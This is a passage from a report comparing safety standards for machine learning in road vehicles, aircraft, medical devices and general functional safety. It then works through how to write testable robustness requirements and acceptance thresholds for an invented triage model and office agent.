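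The main problem with the family is that its standards no longer use common terms. The car industry, for instance, adopted its own four-step scale, which can't be converted exactly to the original levels. A firm that sells the same chip for trains and cars therefore has to prepare two safety arguments, and a parent standard should prevent that duplication. Bisconti and Galisai's scheme could develop the same problem if profiles could redefine the tests as well as the thresholds.

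IEC 61508 also shows how a general standard can become outdated. Engineers can't calculate a failure rate for software as they do for a relay, so the standard recommends development techniques for each level instead. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the three higher levels, but that doesn't help an engineer who wants to put a neural network in a safety function. Alur and colleagues list a newer document on the question, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), but it is a technical report and so contains no requirements.

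The closest precedent for hooks is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), a catalogue of IT security requirements with blanks to fill in. One entry requires a product to react after a certain number of failed logins but leaves the number open. A protection profile selects entries and fills in some of the blanks for a class of product, such as firewalls or smart cards. A vendor then writes a "security target" for its own product, and a laboratory tests the product against that target.

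A certificate was therefore only as meaningful as the document the product was evaluated against. In 2002 Windows 2000 passed an evaluation at assurance level 4 out of 7. Its protection profile assumed that users were not hostile and that attacks were casual or accidental, which did not suit a computer on the internet. A buyer who saw only "level 4" could not have known about these assumptions. Vendors could also submit a security target without following any profile, and so choose which threats the laboratory would consider. Letting AI providers fill in their own blanks carries the same risk.

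The American scheme later accepted only products that followed an approved profile with prescribed tests. This made certificates easier to compare but excluded products for which nobody had written a profile. In 2014 the participating countries agreed to recognise each other's certificates at the higher levels only when the evaluation followed a profile they had developed together.

### Systems that belong to no sector

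The office agent has the same problem as a product without a profile. In one day it may read a patient's letter, book a train and pay an invoice, and no sector will take responsibility for all three tasks.

European law addresses such systems through their intended purpose. According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not expressly and consistently excluded them. This would stop a supplier from advertising an agent for everything and then denying responsibility for the risky uses. But a supplier can also write "not for recruitment" in its manuals, contracts and advertisements and ship the same agent. If an employee then uses it to sort job applications, the exclusion changes who is responsible without making the agent any better at the task.

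Drafters could write profiles by action instead of by sector, much as type B standards cover one hazard across many machines. One profile might cover agents that can spend money, another those that can send data outside the company, and a third those that can delete records. An agent that can do all three would have to meet all three profiles. A florist and a bank would need different payment limits, but they face the same sort of loss, so a profile could scale the limit to the sum at risk. European law already mixes the two approaches. The European Parliament and Council have given the outside bodies that assess AI a set of codes, some for the product law concerned and others for the underlying technology.

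Another option is to divide the requirements by role in the supply chain. The model supplier knows the training data, the integrator decides which tools the agent can use, and the employer decides who may use the agent and for what. In any sector, each can be responsible for what it controls.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) show how hard it is to divide guidance into shared and specific parts. The alliance, an industry association, gives shared guidance for everyone who supplies an AI service and separate guidance for companies that build applications. In its six controls on auditing, the separate guidance mostly repeats the shared text. One of the few additions advises application builders to concentrate on secure integration, checks on inputs and outputs, and protection of users. Roles perhaps differ less in auditing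 than in any other subject, but separate guidance is useful only if it gives each party something to do that the others need not.

The AI Act, as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or tool inside it to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An integrator should read the supplier's terms before choosing a model, because it may need test results that it has no right to demand.

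A system can also be unsafe even when each party fulfils its own duties. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model ignores 99% of hidden instructions and the integrator's filter stops 90% of the messages that carry them. If the two fail independently, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If the messages that fool the model are also the ones that get past the filter, one in 100 does. The supplier and the integrator could each meet their own requirement without knowing which figure is right. A standard that divides duties by role must therefore also name one party to test the whole system. That party still needs a limit on failures to test against, and someone who understands the use has to set it.

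### How the AI Act treats products under sector law

The AI Act applies directly to the triage model but leaves the obstacle detector mostly to rail law, because Annex I lists medical devices in Section A and trains in Section B. Section A also includes toys and radio equipment, and Section B includes motor vehicles and aircraft. Mondaq describes this as a deliberate judgement that general requirements can be added to the existing rules for some products, while other products need tailored requirements.

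In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for the system itself and the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

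Opponents of such moves had warned of a "legal vacuum", a claim DIGITALEUROPE (2026) tried to rebut. Legislators filled part of this gap with a temporary rule. Until machinery has AI standards of its own, a machine that complies with harmonised standards under the AI Act will be presumed to conform with the new AI requirements in machinery law (see *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). EUROGIP, a French body concerned with accidents at work, noted after the change that no AI standards for machinery were available. General standards therefore still matter to machine makers, even though most of the general law no longer applies to them.

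Other sectors in Section B have looser instructions. The Commission's aviation rules need only take the AI Act's requirements "into account", whereas its machinery rules must reflect them and give a consistent level of protection. A committee writing aircraft standards therefore has more room to depart from the general approach than one writing machinery standards.

Medical devices stayed in Section A, although MedTech Europe's *reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats the industry's case for putting AI requirements into medical device law to avoid overlapping duties. Manufacturers may still avoid some duplication, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as a requirement of the AI Act, so that the law can apply in place of that requirement. The Commission must also ask the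 European standards organisations for standards that let a manufacturer satisfy the AI Act and the relevant product law together.

A firm that sells the same obstacle-detecting camera for trains, factory vehicles and surgical robots will face a different legal arrangement for each use. AI requirements have no fixed adoption date under rail law and must be in force under machinery law by August 2028, while the AI Act's own requirements will apply to the surgical robot from that same month. The firm can reuse its test reports for all three uses only if the standards committees use the same definitions and test methods and vary only the operating conditions and limits.

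## How road vehicles, aircraft and medical devices have handled machine learning

Cars, aircraft and medical devices had detailed safety rules long before they used neural networks. Committees and regulators kept most of those rules and replaced the ones that did not work for machine learning. Carmakers had relied on a specification of what each component should do, aircraft makers on code that engineers could trace line by line, and medical regulators on a product that stayed the same after approval.

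### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, is the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. The manufacturer works out what each malfunction could cause and rates the hazard for severity (how badly it could injure people, up to 3), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, up to 4) and controllability (how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm, up to 3).

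The ratings determine one of four safety levels, from A to D. The standard uses a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result if none is zero. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. For example, a fault might make a car brake hard on a busy motorway. Ratings of 3, 4 and 3 put it at level D, which requires the strictest reviews and tests. If most drivers behind could avoid a collision, the controllability rating drops to 2 and the level to C.

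This method assumes that a vehicle is safe if every part does what its designers specified. But a camera can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so makers train a network on examples instead.

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. No component had broken, but the software repeatedly reclassified her and was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

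ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm of this kind. The maker looks for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or a person pushing a bicycle, that expose a weakness in the design. For known dangerous situations, the maker changes the design or restricts where the vehicle may drive. It also uses simulation and test drives to search for unknown ones, until it can argue that those remaining are rare enough. ISO 21448 sets no threshold for this, so the maker chooses its own, for example from the accident rate of human drivers.

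ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It treats data as part of the design, so the maker must write requirements for the dataset, check the dataset against them and maintain it after the vehicle goes on sale. If a car must recognise wheelchair users at night, the training and test data must both contain enough of them. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard but must convert into one or withdraw after three years, or six with an extension.

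None of this solves the problem of having no driver. ISO 26262 allows a lower safety level when a driver can prevent the harm, but a driverless car has no one to do that. Semiconductor Engineering's *UL 4600*, written before the UL 4600 standard came out, describes the standard as a set of tools for cases where driverless operation requires changes to measures that assume a driver.

### UL 4600 and how an assurance case works

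UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, appeared in April 2020. It is 281 pages long but does not prescribe a technology or a test. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman, the engineer who led its development, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). ANSI, the US standards institute, still listed that edition as the most recent in June 2026.

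To build an assurance case, the developer starts with a claim about the whole product in a stated use. It keeps splitting this into smaller claims until it can support each one with evidence, such as a test report. It also has to explain why the smaller claims are enough to prove the main one, and list its assumptions. A reviewer can then object that the evidence is weak, that the smaller claims leave something out, or that an assumption is false where people will use the product.

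UL Standards & Engagement gives an example in which a developer might address pedestrian avoidance with two actions: "maneuver around detected pedestrians" and "stop if can't maneuver". Suppose a developer claims that a driverless shuttle on a university campus does both, and supports the claims with track tests. Even if the evidence is excellent, both claims cover only pedestrians the shuttle has already detected. A reviewer should therefore also require a claim that the shuttle detects people early enough to stop.

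To support that claim, the developer has to know the shuttle's stopping distance, which is vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration. The shuttle has a top speed of 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, and reacts in half a second. On a dry road it slows by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 18 metres to stop. In 1,200 recorded encounters it detected every pedestrian from at least 20 metres away, so the claim seems sound.

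UL 4600 lists prompts to help people find what such an argument has overlooked. Depending on how the standard grades a prompt, the developer must address it, may omit it if they give a reason, or may treat it as advice. The prompts below are invented but work the same way.

| Prompt | What the developer finds | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Poor road grip | On a wet road the shuttle slows by only 3 metres per second every second, so it needs 26 metres to stop | Limits the speed in rain to 34 km/h, which brings the distance just under 20 metres |
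| People hidden from view | A parked van can hide a child until the shuttle is 8 metres away | Passes parked vehicles at 20 km/h, from which it can stop in 8 metres even in rain |
| People with an unusual outline | Only three of the 1,200 encounters involved a wheelchair | Records more encounters before making the claim for wheelchair users |
| Overlap between training and test data | A third of the test recordings come from streets that also appear in the training data | Repeats the test on a campus that the network has never seen |

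In an announcement by Underwriters Laboratories, Koopman describes UL 4600 as a set of requirements and "safety lessons learned". A list based on other people's accidents makes developers consider specific ways they could be wrong, which partly remedies the weakness that the Nimrod inquiry exposed. But a team can still answer every prompt with a reassuring sentence, so UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment.

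The lists also have gaps. The catalogue text that ANSI publishes describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and calls for design teams to add their own prompts. The standard includes physical attacks on sensors in its scope, but it requires little more than a security plan for information security.

The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) notes that many of its prompts suit other autonomous systems but does not provide lists for them. A railway committee could keep the prompt about poor grip, since wet leaves lengthen a train's braking distance, but it would have to add others about tunnels and snow. Almost every prompt for the office agent would be new. These might cover two employees with the same name, or instructions hidden in an attachment.

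### Aircraft

Aviation regulators classify a failure by its worst effect. They require that a catastrophic failure, one that could destroy the aircraft, be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test software for that long, so regulators require more work on software whose failure would do more harm, instead of trying to measure how often it fails. Under DO-178C, the software standard that American and European authorities both accept, software at level A (catastrophic) has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D (minor effects).

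Much of that work consists of tracing. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and test each requirement. This helps engineers find requirements they forgot to implement, as well as code that matches no requirement and may make the aircraft do something nobody asked for. At level C and above, engineers also record which parts of the code their tests have run, because code that no test has run points to a missing test or an unwanted function.

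Neither check works on a neural network. An engineer can trace the line of code "if the aircraft is below 500 feet, sound the warning" to a requirement. But a network consists of thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted, and an engineer can't trace to any requirement why one weight is 0.37 instead of 0.36. The record of tested code is also useless. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

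SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, set up a joint committee on machine learning in aviation in 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to establish why the existing standards couldn't be relied on. It is now writing a standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

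The draft standard adopts a concept from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) called learning assurance. Since engineers can't inspect the weights for errors, they look for errors in the process that produced them. For a camera that finds the runway, this would involve the following steps:

1. Derive requirements for the camera from the safety assessment of the aircraft, including the weather and airports in which it must work.
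2. Specify what the images must contain, then check their labels and look for gaps, such as too few snowy runways.
3. Train the network and test it on separate images.
4. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not changed its behaviour.
5. Test the complete system against the original requirements.

Engineers traditionally draw their work as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The data and training steps in machine learning add a second V, so people in aviation call the result a W.

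EASA also expects the applicant to give an upper limit on how much worse the network might perform on new inputs than in testing. In the simplest version, if a network makes errors on a share e of n independent test images, its true error rate is below e + √(ln 20 / 2n), with 95% confidence. With 1% errors on 10,000 images, the limit is 2.2%. The formula assumes that the test images resemble those the aircraft will meet, so it gives no guarantee if the airline starts flying to an airport with an unusual runway. EASA has funded research on how to show that data are representative and how to guarantee generalisation and robustness.

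The committee also decided that assessors should examine the "machine learning constituent", which SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) defines as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. An error in the code that crops or brightens an image can cause a good network to fail, and an assessor who tested the network alone would miss it.

The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than level C, so it does not cover functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The issue also excludes security and human factors, which separate groups are studying.

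Even this limited text has taken years. The first SAE ballot, in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. Reports on worked examples and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft focuses too heavily on how developers build a model and not enough on the model they install. It wants measurements of the finished product, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The committee's presentation, however, describes its approach as performance-based. The FAA's objection to process requirements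 is a common one, but developers can learn little from measurements alone about conditions that are missing from the test data.

The FAA has meanwhile gained experience with a real application, a small neural network that Collins Aerospace built to recommend a cruising altitude to pilots. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing procedures can accommodate machine learning.

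It was an unusually easy case, however, because engineers who replace an algorithm with a network can compare the two on as many inputs as they like. No algorithm can give the right answer for every camera image of a level crossing, so the maker of a train's obstacle detector has to rely on people to label the images.

EASA began with general rules rather than rules for individual applications. It distinguishes AI that assists people (level 1), AI that cooperates with them and acts under their oversight (level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (level 3). In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A further proposal will apply the specifications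 to individual areas of aviation.

In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its third guidance paper, which adds level 3 and reinforcement learning. These documents are not yet binding, but EASA (2026) recommends that authorities ask applicants about the same matters: the intended function, its limits, the data, the human role and monitoring in service. It warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", since people may trust a system too much or too little.

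### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device against its intended use, meaning what the device is for and which patients it is for. To sell software for detecting strokes in adults, a maker has to show that the software works for that purpose. The FDA's decision applies to the version it reviewed. The maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

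This suits a device that changes every few years. A machine-learning model can improve every few months as hospitals supply new data, but retraining may change its answer for any patient, including those it already handled well. Requiring a new application for each update would keep old models in use longer than necessary, while letting makers update freely would mean that the FDA's approval covered models it had never reviewed. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), which drew on workshops whose case studies included the FDA, recommended that rules on testing and re-approval reflect the level of risk and allow for systems that change over time.

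The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry them out without applying again. Congress gave the agency explicit power to do this in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software two years later. A plan has three parts, which might look like this for the hospital triage model (all details are invented):

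- Description of modifications: the supplier may retrain the model twice a year on data from its customers, without changing its inputs or the type of network.
- Modification protocol: a separate team tests each version on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. The new version must miss no more than 2% of critical patients in each age group, and its miss rate in any group may not exceed that of the originally authorised version by more than half a percentage point. It then runs for two weeks without showing its ratings to nurses. The supplier tells hospitals what has changed and keeps the old version ready.
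- Impact assessment: retraining may help older patients but harm other groups, and the supplier explains how the tests would reveal this.

Suppose the authorised version misses 1.8% of critical patients over 80 and 0.4% of younger ones. After retraining, the figures are 1.1% and 1.0%. Both are below 2%, but the rate for younger patients has risen by 0.6 percentage points, so the supplier cannot release the new version under the plan. It can retrain again, or submit a new application and argue that the benefit to older patients justifies the change.

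The comparison with the original version matters because small increases can add up. If the supplier compared each version only with the previous one, the miss rate for younger patients could rise by 0.4 points at every update, going from 0.4% to 2% in four updates without breaching either limit.

A supplier can also pass by chance if it makes enough attempts. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the supplier tests ten such versions independently, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data. Alur and colleagues consider this area unfinished and call for better statistical tools for models that makers retrain as patient data arrive.

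A plan can cover only changes that the maker can describe in advance, and the FDA expects them to keep the device within its intended use. The triage supplier could not use this plan to extend the model to children. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes that a provider specified before the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification.

### A common base for functional safety

A company that makes warehouse robots or factory presses has no equivalent of these arrangements. ISO and IEC have tried to provide a base for every industry with a companion to the IEC 61508 family. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions.

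TR 5469 also sorts AI technology by how well existing methods can deal with it. Engineers can treat some AI, such as a small decision tree, like ordinary software. Other kinds need additional methods to show that the system has the required properties, and for the rest no known method is sufficient. This helps engineers recognise when to stop looking for a better test and choose a different design.

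That design is often a conventional guard. For example, a neural network might steer a warehouse robot while a separate laser scanner cuts the power when anything comes within a metre. Engineers can verify the scanner by established methods, so the network no longer has to be nearly perfect. Similarly, ordinary software can stop the office agent from paying more than €500 without approval, whatever the model outputs. But a guard works only if a simple rule can detect the danger, and no simple rule can detect whether an email discloses a trade secret.

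ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469, which contains no requirements, with TS 22440, a three-part technical specification that will contain requirements, guidance and examples. BSI says the scope is unchanged and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

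### What other standards can reuse

Aviation's way of defining the unit would suit the office agent. A committee could require suppliers to test the model together with its instructions, mail filter and tools, because a harmless model can become dangerous once it can make payments. The agent also needs something like a change control plan, since model suppliers often release new versions and the employer may have little control over them. A buyer could write a plan into the contract that lets the supplier install a new model if it passes agreed tests, but requires approval before the supplier gives the agent access to another tool.

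The search for dangerous situations that ISO 21448 describes is more useful for the obstacle detector than the aviation draft. A detector that brakes by itself may be all that prevents a fatal collision, and there is not yet an agreed way in aviation to approve learned components for functions that critical. A railway could start as Collins did, by using the detector only to advise the driver. This would provide data at lower risk, as long as false warnings are rare and the driver still watches the track.

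The fields also differ in who sets the threshold, so a committee that borrows a method should check that it doesn't leave the threshold unset.

| | Unit assessed | Source of the threshold | Evidence required | Treatment of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles: ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | A vehicle function, such as automatic braking, including its AI components | The hazard rating for malfunctions; the maker's own criterion for harm without a malfunction | Safety analyses, tests, a search for dangerous situations, and checks on the dataset | The maker analyses the effect of the change and repeats the work it affects |
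| Driverless vehicles: UL 4600 | The whole vehicle and the systems that support it | The developer, who must justify the choice in the assurance case | An assurance case that addresses the prompts, and an independent assessment | The developer revises the case after changes and after incidents that contradict it |
| Aircraft: draft ARP6983/ED-324 and EASA guidance | The models and the data processing they need to run | Requirements from the aircraft's safety assessment, with more rigour for worse failures | Records of data and training, tests on separate data, and proof that the installed model behaves like the trained one | The model doesn't learn in service; an impact analysis shows what the applicant must repeat |
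| Medical devices: FDA | The device in its intended use | The FDA's judgement of the application; for later versions, limits in the authorised plan | Performance tests and, where necessary, clinical studies | The maker may release changes that the plan covers; other significant changes need a new application |

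## Writing requirements that can be tested

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level" of robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. No test can show that a triage model breaks this rule, because its supplier can call any level appropriate. According to Tamponi and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the technical report on neural networks, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No triage model can do this if the nurse has entered only the patient's name. A useful requirement falls between these two, so that a test can separate good models from bad ones.

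### From a legal phrase to a measurement

The drafter should start with the hazard, because it determines which inputs the test has to alter. In a crowded emergency department, a nurse may leave out a patient's blood pressure or enter a temperature in the wrong unit. The hazard is that the model then rates a patient with sepsis as non-urgent.

The drafter then decides what must stay stable. Tamponi and colleagues call this the "robustness of what", as distinct from the "robustness to what", which is the set of disturbances the system must withstand. A supplier might propose accuracy, the share of all ratings that are right, but accuracy can stay the same while the model misses more critical patients. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients are critical. With complete records, the model misses one of them and raises 49 false alarms. With a reading missing from each record, it misses ten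 and raises 40 false alarms. It makes 50 errors each time, so its accuracy stays at 95%, but the share of critical patients it misses rises from 2% to 20%.

Choosing the disturbances is harder, because the list of candidates has no natural end. ISO/IEC 25059, a standard on the quality of AI systems, mentions unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid data, external interference and environmental conditions. Tamponi and colleagues narrow the list by looking at the use case, the data and the model:

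- The use case shows what goes wrong in practice. Emergency nurses type in a hurry, and each hospital has its own abbreviations.
- The data determine what form a disturbance takes. Images suffer from noise, blur and weather, while text suffers from typing errors, substituted words and changes of style.
- The model determines which disturbances it is sensitive to. A decision tree that splits patients at 38°C can change its rating over a tenth of a degree. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, can make a neural network more accurate but leave it more vulnerable to deliberate attack.

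Tamponi and colleagues show how much these choices matter by comparing two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers used a network to detect kidney cancer in tissue slides and attacked the images with six methods, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams reported the chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, before and after the disturbance. A buyer could put the two results side by side in a table, even though only the first measures resistance to attack and only the second measures performance on a new population.

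That metric would also be a poor choice for an acceptance test, because it averages over every possible alarm setting and a hospital uses only one.

A requirement needs to specify the size of a disturbance as well as its type. The drafter can find a realistic size by checking how often nurses omit readings and how many errors their notes contain. When a disturbance leaves too little information for anyone to assess the patient, the system should ask for the missing reading instead of guessing.

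The table lists all the steps for the triage model, with invented details. The last column shows how a supplier could fall short and still comply if the drafter left out that step.

| Step | Triage model | What a supplier could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A missing or wrong entry leads the model to rate a critical patient as non-urgent | Test harmless errors, such as a misspelt surname |
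| Property that must hold | Critical patients still get an urgent rating | Show that overall accuracy is stable |
| Operating conditions | Adult emergency departments where 5% to 20% of arrivals are critical | Test in a quiet walk-in clinic |
| Disturbance | One vital sign missing or in the wrong unit; typing errors in the notes | Add a single typing error to each record |
| Metric | Share of critical patients rated non-urgent | Report an average over all alarm settings |
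| Acceptance threshold | 2% in each age group | Publish a miss rate of 12% and sell the model |
| Confidence | 95% | Test 20 critical patients, find no misses and stop |
| Evidence | Patients from hospitals that supplied no training data | Use patients from the hospitals that trained the model |
| Change that reopens the question | New model, new input form or new group of patients | Rely on the results of a version it no longer sells |

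Bisconti and Galisai want the provider to set and document the rule for the last step in advance. A provider that decides after each update whether the change was significant has a reason to find that it wasn't.

### A weak clause and a strong one

A weak clause for the triage model might read:

"The provider shall ensure that the system is appropriately robust to errors in its input data, and shall document the measures taken."

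A supplier could comply by adding a spelling checker and writing a page about it. Two competent auditors could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either being wrong.

A strong clause takes a decision at each step:

"The system shall rate fewer than 2% of critical patients in each age group as non-urgent, and fewer than 15% of non-critical patients as urgent, when (a) one vital sign is missing, (b) one vital sign is in the wrong unit, or (c) the notes contain typing errors at the rate given in the annex. A critical patient who receives no rating counts as rated non-urgent. The provider shall show with 95% confidence that the system meets each limit in each of these conditions, using patients from at least five emergency departments that supplied no training data. Three emergency physicians who have not seen the ratings shall decide which patients were critical. If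 more than one vital sign is missing, the system shall give no rating and shall name the missing readings. The provider shall repeat the test before it releases a new model or input form, or sells the system for a new group of patients."

Several of these provisions close loopholes. Without the limit on false alarms, a model could pass by rating everyone as urgent. Without the sentence about patients who receive no rating, it could pass by leaving the difficult ones unrated. The physicians must not see the ratings, because a physician who knows a patient was rated non-urgent may be inclined to agree.

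The 2% limit is absolute. Tamponi and colleagues describe a relative limit, where the tester first measures performance under normal conditions and then sets how far it may fall. This isolates the effect of the disturbance, and they would allow a smaller fall where the risk is higher, as in clinical decisions. But a model that misses 10% of critical patients whether their records are complete or incomplete would pass, because its performance doesn't fall. A drafter who wants a relative limit should therefore keep the absolute one as well.

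The clause also combines a statistical requirement with an absolute rule, the one about two missing readings. Alur and colleagues list combining absolute and statistical terms in a formal specification as an unsolved research problem. A drafter writing in ordinary prose can handle a simple case by applying the statistical limit to the model and the absolute rule to the conventional software around it, which engineers can check exhaustively.

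The strong clause is harder to meet and goes out of date sooner. If nurses start dictating their notes, the annex will cover typing errors, which no longer occur, and omit misheard words. That is a reason to put the clause in a profile rather than in the general standard. Tamponi and colleagues propose giving drafters a list of disturbances for each domain, with causes and remedies, so that they don't have to start from nothing. They call for an exhaustive list but admit that nobody can identify every risk. Bisconti and Galisai suggest a useful supplement, which is for the provider to publish a statement of what it has not yet tested.

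### Where thresholds come from

The steps so far can be argued from evidence, but somebody has to choose the 2% threshold. Bisconti and Galisai say that the tolerance for error depends on the domain's risks, its regulation and society's expectations. This explains why thresholds differ but doesn't provide a method for setting one. Committees generally base the number on existing performance, a calculation of tolerable risk, the state of the technology or a public decision, each of which involves a judgement that is obscured in a different way.

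Existing performance is the most intuitive benchmark, but a model that misses 2% of critical patients is not necessarily an improvement on triage nurses who miss 3%. The comparison depends on which nurses the researchers observed and how they found the misses. The average can also hide errors concentrated in one group, such as patients over 80. Because nurses will use the model, the relevant comparison is between a nurse with the model and a nurse without it.

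The choice of benchmark matters a lot even in driving, where the data are far better than in hospitals. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, compares its cars with human drivers on similar streets. Its benchmark for crashes with a reported injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car with four such crashes per million miles would have a lower crash rate than human drivers in San Francisco but about twice their rate in Phoenix. Waymo also corrects the human figures for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. If that estimate is right, the true human rate is almost 50% higher than the recorded one.

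Standards writers can calculate a tolerable error rate by working backwards from the amount of harm that would be acceptable, as aircraft engineers do when they allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Suppose a hospital sees 100,000 emergency patients a year, of whom 5,000 are critical. A model that misses 2% of the critical patients misses 100 a year. If nurses catch 80 of those errors and one in ten of the other 20 patients dies because of the delay, the model causes two deaths a year. A hospital that would accept no more than one death in five years therefore needs a miss rate of no more than 0.2%.

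This calculation ties the number to the severity of the harm, but the result is only as reliable as the intermediate figures, all of which are invented here and would be uncertain in reality. If nurses come to trust the model and catch only half its errors, the same miss rate causes two and a half times as many deaths. The calculation also leaves out the deaths the model prevents, and its result depends on whether the committee counts deaths per hospital or across every hospital that bought the product.

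A committee can instead set the threshold at what the best available systems achieve. "As resilient as possible" is a threshold of this kind. Such a threshold stops a committee from demanding something nobody can build, and it keeps negligent suppliers out of the market. But the best available system may still be too dangerous to use. Suppliers also know more than anyone else about what is achievable, and they have a reason to understate it.

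The last source is a decision by people with the authority to make it, such as a legislature, a regulator or a hospital board. Some decision of this kind is unavoidable. For example, a triage model that raises more alarms misses fewer critical patients but makes the others wait longer, and nobody can measure how many hours of waiting one missed patient is worth. The people who bear the risk may have had no say in a public decision, and this is hard to see once the number is in a standard, because it looks like a technical finding. The same choice is harder to justify when a committee of suppliers and consultants makes it without saying so.

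It therefore makes sense to check a number against more than one source and to print the reasons beside it. If no model can achieve the tolerable rate, the committee should keep the limit and restrict the use, for example by having a doctor see every patient over 80.

For the office agent, nobody may be able to justify a number yet. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards then require a staged release, in which the provider gives more users access step by step, with safeguards and monitoring. The agent might begin by drafting payments for an employee to approve, and later make payments of up to €50 by itself. Staged release works for errors that somebody notices, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. However, Alur and colleagues point out that monitoring during operation lacks ground truth, meaning that nobody knows at the time what the right answer was. For example, nobody may ever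 discover that the agent sent a confidential file to a plausible but wrong address.

### How many tests a threshold needs

A threshold means little unless the standard also specifies how confident the tester must be that the system meets it. The simplest case is a test in which the system makes no errors.

Suppose the model misses a share p of critical patients. It rates one such patient correctly with probability 1 − p, and it rates n of them correctly in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the cases are independent. The tester wants a model at the limit to have no more than a 5% chance of getting through by luck, so (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of tests:

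n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For small values of p, this is close to 3/p. The 30,000 encounters for the train's obstacle detector came from this approximation.

The tests must include the cases that the limit covers. Testing the model on thousands of patients with sprained ankles doesn't measure how often it misses a heart attack. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of critical patients, the tester needs 299 critical patients. If 5% of arrivals are critical, the hospital has to collect data on about 6,000 patients to find that many.

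| Limit on the miss rate | Critical patients needed, with no misses | Arrivals needed if 5% are critical |
|---|---|---|
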